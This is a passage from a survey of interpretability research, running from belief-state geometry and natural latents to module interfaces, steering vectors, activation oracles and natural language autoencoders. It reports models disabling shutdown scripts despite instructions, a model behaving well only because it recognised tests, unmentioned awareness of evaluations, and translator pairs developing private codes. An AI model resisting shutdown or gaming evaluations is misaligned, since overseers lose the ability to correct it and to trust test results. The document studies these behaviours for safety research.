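Another approach starts from the data instead of the network. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked what any good predictor must track. If a hidden process generates the text, the best possible predictor needs a probability for each state the process might be in. These probabilities form its belief state, which it updates with each new token.

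Imagine a machine with two hidden states. In state A it prints H three-quarters of the time and otherwise T, and in state B it does the reverse. After each letter it changes state with a probability of 10%. Someone who has seen nothing gives state A a probability of 0.5. One H raises this to 0.75, and the chance of a change of state brings it back to 0.70. A second H takes it to 0.80, while a T would have taken it to 0.45. In general, the update after token $x$ is

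$$b' = \frac{b\,T^{(x)}}{b\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}$$

where $b$ lists the current probabilities, $T^{(x)}$ gives the chance of printing $x$ while moving from each state to each other state, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so that dividing makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

A belief over two states is a point on a line, while a belief over three is a point in a triangle, and the points that can occur there may form an intricate pattern. The researchers therefore knew what shape to look for before they examined the network. They trained a small transformer on a process with three hidden states whose beliefs form a fractal, then fitted a linear map from the residual stream to the belief states. The fractal appeared in the activations and became sharper as training went on.

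A second process printed two random bits and then a third that was 1 if exactly one of the first two was 1. Whether the first bit is 0 or 1, the second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the possible continuations differ. The network represented such cases differently, although the information was spread over several layers. It therefore represented more than the probabilities of the next token.

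Later papers from the same line of research examine how a transformer could do this. Beliefs change one token at a time, while attention combines all the earlier tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025) works out the approximate update that attention can perform and uses it to predict the patterns inside small transformers. *Transformers Learn Factored Representations* (2026) addresses how large the number of hidden states can get. Five independent processes with three states each have 243 joint states. A single belief over all of them needs 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs need only 10 in total. The trained networks tended to represent the beliefs separately, and early in training they did so even when the processes were not fully independent.

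That preference matters for high-level variables because it means training can split a complicated world into parts without anyone designing it to. However, the evidence comes from artificial processes whose states the researchers had written down, and nobody has a list of such states for English. The linear fit also shows only that the beliefs can be read from the activations. To show that later layers use them, someone would have to change a belief and check that the predictions change to match.

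### Grouping components by how they respond

Researchers at Timaeus, which applies a branch of statistics called singular learning theory to AI safety, measure susceptibilities. These describe how each component of a network would respond to a small shift in its training data, for example towards computer code or legal text. The researchers need neither an algorithm nor a model of the data to measure them.

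Retraining the network for every shift would be slow. Instead, they sample many settings of the weights close to the trained ones and look at what varies together. Up to a constant, the susceptibility of component $C$ is

$$\chi_C = -\text{Cov}(\phi_C, \Delta L)$$

Here $\phi_C$ is how much the loss rises because of changes to the weights in $C$, and $\Delta L$ is the loss on the shifted data minus the loss on the original data. Suppose the weight changes that damage one attention head are especially bad for the loss on code. Then $\phi_C$ and $\Delta L$ rise together, and the head has a negative susceptibility to code. More code in the training data would constrain that head's weights more tightly. A head has a susceptibility near zero if changes to its weights have no special effect on the loss on code.

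*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tabulated how every attention head in a three-million-parameter transformer responded to a range of data shifts, then extracted the main patterns of variation. These patterns separated the induction heads from heads that complete common short sequences, though the method used no prior information about either type. A follow-up, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025), mapped the responses during training. The maps showed the known induction circuit and an unfamiliar structure that seems to be involved in counting spaces.

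*Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) grouped predictions instead of heads. It gave slightly more weight to one token in one context at a time, recorded how all the components responded, and grouped the tokens that produced similar responses. In Pythia-14M, this produced 510 interpretable clusters, including grammatical patterns, code and mathematical notation. About half matched features from sparse autoencoders, which is reassuring because the two methods start from different measurements. The other half may include structure that the autoencoders miss.

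A list of five hundred clusters shows which predictions the network treats alike, but not what it computes for them or how the clusters depend on one another. The researchers also choose which components to measure, so a mechanism spread thinly over many heads might leave no clear pattern.

### Why the same variables might appear everywhere

All of these methods would be more useful if different networks tended to learn the same variables, and if people already used those variables. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, both are true. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that only a small summary of any part of the world matters to things far away from it, so many different learners, human and artificial, should settle on roughly the same summaries.

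Wentworth and David Lorell made this precise with natural latents. A latent is a variable that nobody observes directly but that helps explain what they do observe. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the observations. A latent $\Lambda$ is natural if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, the observations are independent of one another: $P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda)$.
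- **Redundancy.** Any single observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$. A weaker version requires only that $\Lambda$ can still be worked out when any one observation is missing.

Suppose a room's temperature is a whole number of degrees, and several thermometers measure it, each with its own random error of less than half a degree. The temperature is a natural latent. It satisfies mediation because it accounts for everything the readings have in common, and redundancy because you can find it by rounding any one of them. Whether the temperature is above freezing satisfies redundancy but not mediation, since two readings still rise and fall together when you know the answer. The temperature plus the first thermometer's error fails redundancy because the second thermometer carries no information about that error, though it does satisfy mediation.

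Any variable $M$ that satisfies mediation determines any variable $\Lambda$ that satisfies redundancy. By redundancy, $\Lambda$ can be computed from $X_1$ alone and also from $X_2$ alone. Given $M$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two computed values are independent as well. But both values equal $\Lambda$, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it is constant, so $\Lambda$ is fixed once $M$ is known. In the thermometer example, this means that any variable that explains why the thermometers agree must contain the temperature. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that the conclusion holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

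For trained networks, the guarantee would mean that a human concept can be recovered from a network's internal state if the concept is a natural latent of the data and the state captures everything that the relevant observations have in common. The same would be true of any later model whose state meets that condition, whatever its architecture. If the network's own variable is also a natural latent, each variable can be computed from the other, so the two differ only in how their values are labeled.

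The theorem leaves open how complicated the computation is, so the concept could be recoverable only through the kind of elaborate map that Sutter and colleagues warned about. It also doesn't imply that the network stores the concept in one place or uses it to act. Which concepts qualify is also unclear. Temperature is an easy case, but nobody has shown that "honest" or "trying to deceive the user" meets either condition.

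### Discovery or confirmation

The methods differ most in what a researcher must know before starting.

| Method | What the researcher supplies | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | An algorithm with its variables | A location for each variable and a score |
| Comparison of two models | The models and their circuits | Whether they seem to share an algorithm |
| Belief-state geometry | The process behind the data | Whether the activations have the predicted shape |
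| Susceptibilities | Components and shifts in the data | Groups that respond alike |
| Natural latents | A set of observations | Conditions that a variable must meet |

Only susceptibilities, like parameter decomposition, discover groups that nobody specified in advance. Distributed alignment search tests a guess about the network. Belief-state geometry falls in between because it starts from knowledge of the data instead, and that knowledge is certain when the data is artificial. Natural latents are a standard for judging candidate variables, and a search procedure built on them would still need a way to choose which observations to compare.

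The methods that test guesses have also been applied to larger models. Alignment search already runs on models with eight billion parameters, while the 510 clusters come from a model with 14 million, about 5,000 times smaller than Chinchilla. A sensible combination would use the clusters to suggest a variable and interchange interventions on new inputs to test it. Someone would still have to turn a cluster of predictions that respond alike into a variable with definite values, and no method here automates that step. It might be easier at the interfaces Ruthenis proposes to study, because a module that depends on the rest of the network through a narrow channel can receive only a few variables.

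## The case for studying the interfaces between modules

A module can use the messages it receives through a channel only if they have reliable meanings. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, Ruthenis argues that cooperating modules will therefore develop a data format, a consistent set of rules for what messages mean. A researcher who learns the rules could then read every message on the channel, including messages nobody has studied.

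### The customer and the sculptor

Ruthenis starts with a customer and a sculptor who want to trade. The customer has all kinds of resources but can't sculpt. The sculptor can make any sculpture in a large set but needs materials. Neither can get a sculpture made alone, so they need a channel between them, which Ruthenis calls an interface. The customer's message has to specify one sculpture out of all the possible ones, and the sculptor's reply has to specify the resources for it. Each side also needs an interpreter, a rule that turns a message into an action.

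With only ten possible sculptures, they could number them and send "4". This works as long as "4" means the same sculpture every time.

A numbered list becomes impractical when the set is large. Suppose every sculpture has three figures, and each figure has one of ten expressions, ten heights and ten poses. That makes a billion possible sculptures. Instead of numbering them all, a message can give the choices one by one, such as "figure 1: expression 3, height 7, pose 2". The sculptor then has to learn only 30 meanings and the order of the nine slots. This makes the interpreter smaller and lets it handle requests that nobody has made before. The message stays the same length, because a number on the full list would also take nine digits.

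Ruthenis expects the modules of a trained network to arrive at data formats for the same reasons. The argument depends on the network having specialised modules, and a commenter who had spent five years reading database code doubted that working software must have any. A reliable code can also be hard to learn. If a billion sculptures were numbered in random order, the code would be perfectly reliable, but an eavesdropper who learned what one number meant would know nothing about the next. The code becomes easy to learn only in the last step, when messages are built from parts. Ruthenis is more cautious about this step and writes that we "might see this modularity reflected in the messages". Training gives some reason to expect messages built from parts, since a network needs far fewer examples to learn 30 meanings than a billion.

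### Reading and editing messages

Ruthenis claims two advantages for this approach. The first is that researchers understand more for the same effort. Working out the 30 meanings would let them read all billion requests, while explaining one feature only helps them understand that feature.

The second is editability. It is hard to change a model's weights and get only the effect you want, because a feature often causes only part of the effect researchers attribute to it, or has side effects they didn't expect. An interface exists to influence the receiving module, so Ruthenis expects changes to it to have predictable effects. To get a smiling figure, you would change one slot in the request and leave the sculptor's technique alone.

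It may be difficult to get both advantages at the same interface. The pressure towards a shared format is strongest when many modules read the same messages. As another commenter on the post suggests, if modules A and B already exchange messages, it will probably be easier for a new module C to learn their protocol than for B to learn another one. But editing a message that many modules read affects all of those modules. Ruthenis's claim about small side effects fits a private channel between two components better than it fits a transformer's residual stream, which every later layer can read.

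### Seven candidate interfaces

The interfaces to expect depend on which modules a capable AI would have. Ruthenis thinks there are good arguments for three kinds: a world-model, which stores concepts and knowledge about the world; heuristics, which he also calls shards, learned habits that activate in particular situations and push towards particular actions; and a planner, which searches for a way to reach whatever goal it receives.

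In an AI agent that books travel, for example, the world-model would hold what the agent knows about trains, prices and the user's calendar. The planner would put together itineraries and compare them. One heuristic might lead the agent to ask before spending money, while another leads it to finish quickly. Because heuristics can conflict, Ruthenis also expects a coordination mechanism that determines which ones take precedence.

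| Interface | What would pass through it | Would it have a consistent format? |
|---|---|---|
| World-model to heuristics | The context that activates each heuristic | No, each heuristic would learn its own way of reading |
| Heuristics to coordination mechanism | How strongly each heuristic favours an action | Yes, because all of them must connect to it |
| Coordination mechanism to planner | A summary of which heuristics are active | Probably, because the planner would plug into an existing summary |
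| World-model to planner | Knowledge needed for a plan | Yes, because the planner may need any concept |
| Planner to world-model | New concepts and heuristics | Yes, for the same reason |
| Planner to its later self | Earlier thoughts and plans | Less certain, and perhaps not separate from the world-model's |
| Outside world to the rest of the agent | The world-model as a whole | Yes, throughout |

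The first of these is the only one for which Ruthenis expects no consistent format. He describes it as a set of separate interfaces. He also sees no reason for heuristics to resemble one another inside, so researchers would still have to work out how each one operates separately, as with the programs made from perturbed machine code.

He is most excited about the world-model as a whole and about write access to it. If all its concepts follow the same format, a researcher who learned to find and edit them could perhaps solve the entire problem of AI alignment, which is to make an AI pursue what its developers intend. This very large claim depends on the world-model being a single module.

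In *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a follow-up from January 2023, Ruthenis explains why an AI might combine its knowledge into a single world model. An AI that plays chess and also argues with people could keep separate knowledge for each task. But if its opponent talks during the match, combining the two becomes useful, because a heated argument may distract them from the board and their moves may reveal how they think. A planner can't know in advance which facts will matter, so it needs access to all of them.

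Ruthenis admits that the language models of the time did not seem to have a unified world-model. He cites an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then wrote about the tower as if it were in Rome, but didn't mention the tower when it wrote about Rome. A model that kept all its facts about Rome in one place should have mentioned it. Edits to facts about cheese also failed to carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

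He suggests that the unified world-model might exist but be hard to see, that it might become useful only in more capable systems, or that there might be no pressure to form one. He favours a mix of the first two explanations. Researchers can check the second by testing whether edits spread more completely as models improve. The first is harder to test, because a failed edit could always mean they edited the wrong place.

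### Why Ruthenis calls it a fallback

Ruthenis would rather have general tools for discovering structure, and writes in the original post that he "wouldn't actually place [his] hopes on" the interface approach. The approach is attractive because researchers could understand large parts of a model's cognition with the ad-hoc methods they already have, since work on a format helps explain everything the format can express. But he thinks this work could begin only once an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, exists, and that by then it would probably be too late.

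The post doesn't spell out why researchers couldn't start on weaker models, but a simple case shows part of the difficulty. Suppose one module writes a message by multiplying its activations by a matrix $W$, and another reads the message by multiplying it by $R$. For any invertible matrix $M$,

$$(R M^{-1})(M W) = R W$$

A second network could write with $MW$ and read with $RM^{-1}$, giving identical answers with messages that could look completely different. The argument from the customer and the sculptor explains why each network would have a format, but it gives no reason to expect two networks to share one. A structure-discovery tool can be improved on small models and then used on a new one, but knowledge of a small model's format is useful there only if the new model uses the same format. Weaker models may also lack a planner.

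*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* is more hopeful about starting early. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, theorists could work out much of a world-model's organisation before anyone builds an AGI. Ruthenis does not claim the same for plans, whose formats may differ even between AGI systems.

Studying interfaces can also only partly replace the general tools, because researchers have to find an interface before they can study it. Ruthenis himself puts a high priority on identifying modules and understanding what modularity is. If that requires a structure-discovery tool, studying interfaces makes such a tool more useful but does not replace it.

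Another possibility is to build the boundaries in, so that researchers know where the interface is. Ruthenis points to earlier work that trained a world-model first and then a much simpler controller on top of it. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) gives some reason for optimism about what researchers would find at such an interface. It examined two separately trained world-models of very different design, which had learned the games Breakout and Pong. Linear maps could read off the score and the positions of objects, and more flexible maps were only slightly better. Shifting the activations along the directions found this way also changed the models' predictions. But these games have very few variables, and people already knew what they were.

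Ruthenis's later *Research Agenda: Synthesizing Standalone World-Models* proposes building only an interpretable world-model, without an agent. He is cautiously optimistic that this could be safe, but warns that the process that builds the model might develop dangerous aims of its own.

### An interface view is a summary

Erik Jenner, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment on Ruthenis's original post that interfaces are one case of a more general idea. A researcher can draw a network as a graph, sort its nodes into groups, and discard each group's internal workings. This leaves a smaller graph of the groups and the connections between them, which mathematicians call a quotient. For example, sorting the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small into ten modules would reduce its roughly 32,000 connections to at most 90 one-way connections between modules.

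In *Subsets and quotients in interpretability* (2022), Jenner contrasts subsets with quotients. A subset describes part of a network in full detail, like a chapter of a book, while a quotient describes the whole network in less detail, like a summary. The circuit for indirect objects in GPT-2 small is a subset. Jenner thought that researchers had neglected quotients and that the two would work best together. For example, a quotient might show which module reasons about human psychology, and researchers could then study that module in detail.

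A summary also has to be accurate. *Research agenda: Formalizing abstractions of computations* (Jenner, 2023) proposes a test similar to the one for causal abstraction. Let $f$ be one step of the full computation, $\alpha$ the map that throws away detail, and $g$ one step of the summary. For every state $m$, a perfect summary satisfies

$$\alpha(f(m)) = g(\alpha(m))$$

The summary can predict its own next state without the missing details. This can fail if the sculptor has a private stock of marble and asks for less when the stock is high. Two identical requests may then get different replies, which can't be predicted from the current request alone. Jenner calls such abstractions leaky, and expects most real ones to be leaky to some degree. For a neural network, a list of messages may predict behaviour poorly if modules store important information that the messages leave out.

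A summary can pass the test by keeping everything or by keeping nothing, so Jenner also wants the summary to be as small as possible and to predict the parts of the output that matter.

Jenner also points out that interfaces exist at several levels. In ordinary software, small helper functions combine into larger functions, which belong to still larger modules, and each level has its own interfaces. Ruthenis's candidates are all near the top. Jenner is interested in lower ones too, and guesses that a high-level data format might consist of several low-level interfaces.

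Researchers can study small interfaces now, which weakens the objection about timing. For example, the name and position signals from the S-Inhibition Heads in GPT-2 small look like a message with two slots. If the same slots had the same meanings in other tasks, that would be evidence of a format in a model from 2019. One circuit can't show this, so researchers have to compare messages across many tasks and layers.

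Jenner also argues that an interface with few connections may not carry human concepts. Researchers often find modules by looking for sparse connections between them, which make the summary simpler. But people can understand the summary only if they can describe the messages briefly in terms they know. These aims can conflict, as in a compressed file, which is smaller than the original text but much harder to read. Jenner thinks some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis should imply that sparse interfaces carry human concepts, but he calls the argument hand-wavy and would like someone to formalise it.

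### What the messages leave out

Even a researcher who could read every message between modules would not know how the modules produced them. The sculptor's reply gives the amount of marble the job needs, but the researcher can't tell from it whether the sculptor made a careful estimate or a lucky guess.

Researchers also can't tell from a message alone what its receiver will do. Suppose the travel agent's world-model contains the information that the user would object to a charge. The planner might drop the charge, or it might use that information to hide it. To find out which, researchers would have to change the message and see what happens to the plan. They might also have to study the planner itself, which is the kind of work that studying the interface was supposed to avoid.

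*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* (2025) discusses a related conflict. Studies of internal activations suggest that transformers trained on tasks such as the board game Othello have robust world-models, while studies of behaviour cast doubt on this. One possible explanation is that a network represents the board but doesn't always use that representation. The paper instead argues that behavioural tests may fail to bring out everything a model can do. Under either explanation, finding a world-model in the activations is weak evidence about how the whole system will act.

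### Retargeting the search

The most ambitious use for this knowledge is to give an AI a new goal directly, as John Wentworth proposes in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). Developers would first find the AI's internal concept for what they want it to pursue. They would then find the AI's search process, the part that looks for ways to reach a goal, and rewire it to aim at that concept.

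The proposal relies on two assumptions. The natural abstraction hypothesis has to hold, so that the AI has a suitable concept. The AI must also have a general search process that works with different goals. The travel agent's planner would then receive its goal as a message, and developers could replace "minimise the price" with "do what the user intends" without changing the rest of the planner.

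Wentworth expects that developers would have to write the goal in the AI's internal concept language instead of finding it ready-made. Knowing the data format would help them do this. Ruthenis suggests that someone who can read and edit the world-model may need to find only the target, not the search process.

If it worked, the method would remove the risk that training gives an AI a different goal from the one its developers intended, though they would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth says the method isn't robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. He also thinks developers would have to repeat the procedure during training, before a badly aimed search process became capable. The target concept may also be a problem, since *The Pointer Resolution Problem* argues that even if an AI has concepts for the things people care about,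 they could be very fuzzy.

Commenters on Wentworth's post mainly disagree about whether capable AIs will have a search process of this kind. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks they probably won't. Search takes a lot of computation, so a model might use learned heuristics to come up with ten plans and then choose the best. Most of the intelligence would be in coming up with the plans, so changing the goal used to choose among them would have little effect.

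Wentworth replies that some heuristics adapt to the goal automatically. In a maze, you can estimate the distance to any destination by ignoring the walls and measuring a straight line:

$$d = \sqrt{(x-x_{\text{goal}})^2 + (y-y_{\text{goal}})^2}$$

The estimate changes if the goal moves. Another commenter gives the opposite example of Stockfish, a chess program whose heuristics are specific to winning. Those heuristics would be little help if the goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, and someone would have to recompute the program's endgame tables.

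Both examples are real, so the disagreement is about which one a capable AI would resemble. Jenner and colleagues later reported that a chess-playing neural network uses information about future moves to choose its current one. That is evidence of learned planning, but a network can look ahead and still be as specialised for winning as Stockfish.

Shah also prefers alignment methods that still help when interpretability tools are poor. One is debate, in which AIs argue against each other and a judge decides between them. A debater could point out that its opponent is thinking about making a pathogen, even if the tools could show only whether particular neurons were active. Retargeting the search can't use such weak evidence.

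## The case for partial tools without full reverse engineering

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team has adopted Shah's preference for methods that still work with poor tools. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It now tries to make advanced AI safer with whatever partial understanding it can get, and it says Shah was right about much of this well before the team was.

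The team turned to partial tools partly out of disappointment with full reverse engineering. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations with significant errors, and the team sees no sign that the errors will go away. When researchers disable a component, other parts of the network compensate, as the backup heads in GPT-2 small do, which makes causal tests hard to interpret. Frontier models also now do much of their work by writing out long chains of thought before answering and by calling outside software, and most existing techniques struggle with both.

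Models have also become more interesting to study. Until 2025, researchers mostly had to theorise about models that behave well because they detect that they are being tested, but now they can experiment on such models.

The team suspects that a network has some clear structure behind its main behaviours and a long tail of messy heuristics that also matter for performance. It thinks interpretability has succeeded only with the clear structure, and is willing to leave the tail unexplained.

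### Choosing a task before a method

The team wants every project to have a proxy task, a test on today's models that tracks progress towards a goal for future ones. If the goal is to uncover a powerful AI's hidden aims, the task might be to find a secret aim that other researchers have trained into a model. The task also has to be a good stand-in for the goal. A lie detector that only detects explicit reasoning such as "I should lie now" could score well on a benchmark and still miss strategic deception.

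This advice comes from the team's own experience. It spent the first half of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders without knowing how that error related to their usefulness. It learned more when it tried to use them. For example, it had predicted that classifiers built on autoencoder features would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Nanda (2025) concludes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but that simpler tools work better when researchers already know which concept they want.

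The team also recommends trying the simplest method first, even if it never looks inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even after being explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its chain of thought and found that it was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied. This explanation may not apply to other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

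### Probes and steering vectors

When the text isn't enough, the next simplest tools are probes and steering vectors. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, training determines $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. A probe that detects requests to build weapons could check every conversation using one dot product per token. But it needs labelled examples, so it finds only what somebody thought to look for.

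A steering vector changes the model's behaviour instead of reading its state. The simplest kind is the difference between the activations on two contrasting prompts, which researchers add to or subtract from the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{user}})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's usual tests, but it had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user. When the team subtracted this vector from the model's activations, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time.

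The DeepMind team calls this a model example of its approach, because a vector from one pair of prompts worked better than sparse autoencoders, and nobody needed to know how the model recognises tests. But a steering vector can change more than the concept it is named for. Suppose one coordinate of the activation represents "this is a test" and another represents "be careful about the rules". If the two prompts give (2, 1) and (0, 0), the steering vector is their difference, (2, 1). Subtracting it from an activation of (2, 3) leaves (0, 2), so the model also becomes less careful, and any extra misbehaviour might come from that. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened with Sonnet 4.5, but lists it as a problem researchers must check for.

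### The comparison with weather

The DeepMind team gave up on full reverse engineering because of its own results. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, an essay in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue that full reverse engineering was the wrong goal from the start. They see neural networks as complex systems, in which huge numbers of weakly connected parts produce patterns that no single part contains. Meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracking every molecule, and few psychologists explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron.

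Hendrycks and Hiscott also point out that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind takes up about a kilobyte, roughly a billionth of the size. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. The explanation must therefore leave things out, and they expect it to lose the edge cases, where many of the risks lie.

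They recommend representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to high-level properties such as honesty, then strengthens or weakens those patterns. Steering vectors are a simple example. Hendrycks and his collaborators have used the approach to make models more honest and harder to attack and to remove dangerous knowledge from them. The Sonnet 4.5 result, which came a few months after the essay, also fits this view.

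The argument from size is strong against a short summary of an entire model, but weaker against a short explanation of one decision, which may involve only a small part of the network. It also applies to representation engineering, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter summary than a circuit and should lose edge cases too. Weather forecasting is also an imperfect comparison. Meteorologists can check a forecast against the next day's weather, which doesn't change because someone measures it, but a model that recognises tests may behave well in all of them.

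### Activation oracles

Probes and steering vectors start from a concept that a researcher has chosen, while newer tools translate activations into ordinary language. LatentQA, a method introduced in 2024, trains a language model to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. The training data came from chats in which the assistant was instructed to adopt a persona, such as a pirate. The translating model learned to answer questions such as "What is the assistant's tone?" from the activations alone, with correct answers based on the instruction.

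Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained more general translators on about a million examples. They added yes-or-no questions about texts and a task that needs no human labels, in which the oracle predicts up to 20 tokens just before or after the ones whose activations it receives. To insert an activation $v$, they add it to the oracle's own activation $h$ at a placeholder token, scaled to the same length:

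$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

Training an oracle for an eight-billion-parameter model took only 10 GPU-hours. The researchers tried the oracles on models that another group had fine-tuned to keep secrets, and on models the researchers had fine-tuned themselves to give harmful advice on topics such as money or medicine.

| What the oracle had to find | Activation oracle | Best earlier interpretability method |
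|---|---|---|
| A secret word the model hints at | 21% | 4% |
| A coded instruction the model follows | 59% | 52% |
| What a model's harmful fine-tuning was about | 2 out of 5 | 2 out of 5 |

These results are impressive because the oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. But an oracle can sometimes succeed by text inversion, reconstructing the original text from the activations and answering from that text. To test for this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about invented people, then prompted the models with only a name, as in "My name is Maria Silva". The oracle had to give facts such as the person's favourite food. It was right about 14% of the time for open models, compared with 5% without oracle training, and 35% of the time for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time when asked directly, so the oracles recovered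 only a small part of the information stored in the models.

The oracles also output guesses without indicating uncertainty. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) traces some of the weaknesses to the training data and suggests feeding in activations from several layers, but it describes text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating the oracles.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also give the oracle a hint. Someone who asks whether the model thinks its user is Russian may get a plausible yes. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoided this by removing the question. Their tool consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the model under study. A verbalizer turns an activation into a description of less than 500 tokens. A reconstructor reads only the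 description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards both for a close match, which the researchers measure by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\hat h$ is the reconstruction and $\bar h$ is the average activation. A reconstruction that always equals the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

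This score doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are readable, and in early runs they sometimes became garbled while the score improved. The researchers therefore first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which gave a score of 0.3–0.4. Further training raised the score to 0.6–0.8, and the descriptions stayed readable, though the writing got worse.

Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely lowered the score, so the information seems to be in their meaning and not in a hidden code. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing the descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, like the earlier Haiku model, plans to end its couplet with "rabbit". The researchers replaced the rabbit in the description with a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the outputs as a steering vector. This worked about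 half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd.

The tool has already helped explain real problems. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, long before it wrote anything in Russian. This led the researchers to suspect that some prompts in the training data had been translated into English while their replies had not, and they found such examples.

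The tool also picked up signs that Opus 4.6 recognised tests without mentioning it. The researchers read descriptions at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. They flagged only two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The method also misses cases, since on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model openly said it suspected a test in more transcripts than the method flagged.

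### Invented content

Natural language autoencoders often make false claims, and more training did not make these less frequent. For one text about Korean historical records, the description named a specific chronicle that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several nearby tokens. They could check these claims against the text, which isn't possible for claims about what the model privately believes.

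A good reconstruction does not prove that a description is true. A verbalizer could write "violin" whenever a text is about tax and still get an excellent score if the reconstructor learned the same code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that jointly trained pairs consistently developed such private codes in an artificial setting where the right answers were known.

Descriptions can also identify an activation without explaining it. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because ten yes-or-no facts can distinguish 1,024 candidates. A description could therefore pass with ten useful details and any number of false ones. Linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

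Researchers are working on remedies. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) trains the translator to prefer accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a post from December 2025, recommends splitting the translator into two parts. The first compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the second answers questions using only that list, so a person can inspect what the answer was based on.

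### The defence of full understanding

Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, replied to the DeepMind team within days. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he compares partial tools to debugging software by printing out a few values at a time. Each experiment gives a little information, and the overall picture can be misleading. Full understanding is more like using a proper debugger, which can expose wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making.

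Gao's other main argument is that future AI will probably be very different from current models. Researchers can't tell when a safety method will stop working unless they know why it works. Subtracting a vector worked on Sonnet 4.5, but that gives little reason to trust it on a model that represents tests differently.

Gao agrees that research needs measurable progress, but thinks ambitious work already has good measures. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest ones, which he takes as a reason to improve the methods. He cites as progress his team's recent circuits, which explain behaviours about as complex as indirect object identification with around half a dozen neurons and attention channels. The 2022 circuit for indirect object identification had 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total. This comparison overstates the progress, because the small circuits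 come from models that the team trained from scratch with most weights set to zero. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to existing models.

Another criticism of the pragmatic programme, made in 2026, was that judging work by task metrics can discourage research aimed at understanding. Work on a model's internals is slow and expensive, but it has to compete with faster, cheaper methods such as prompting. A project that discovers something true about a network but doesn't improve the metric looks like a failure, and eventually nobody starts such projects.

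The DeepMind team has a partial answer, since its proxy tasks can test understanding directly. For example, a researcher who claims to know why a model deceives users could test that claim by predicting the smallest change to the prompt that would stop the deception. The team also leaves room for curiosity-driven projects, though it likes to check after about two weeks whether they are making progress. But it holds work on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, which would count against methods such as parameter decomposition, which had to start with networks whose parts were known. The team says that some researchers should keep pursuing the ambitious goal, so the disagreement is partly about how many researchers should do so.

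### How much understanding is enough

The two sides often have different purposes in mind. Finding suspicious behaviour takes the least understanding, because a tool that is usually wrong can still be useful if someone can check its suggestions. The tip about Russian speakers was useful because the researchers could look for the faulty data.

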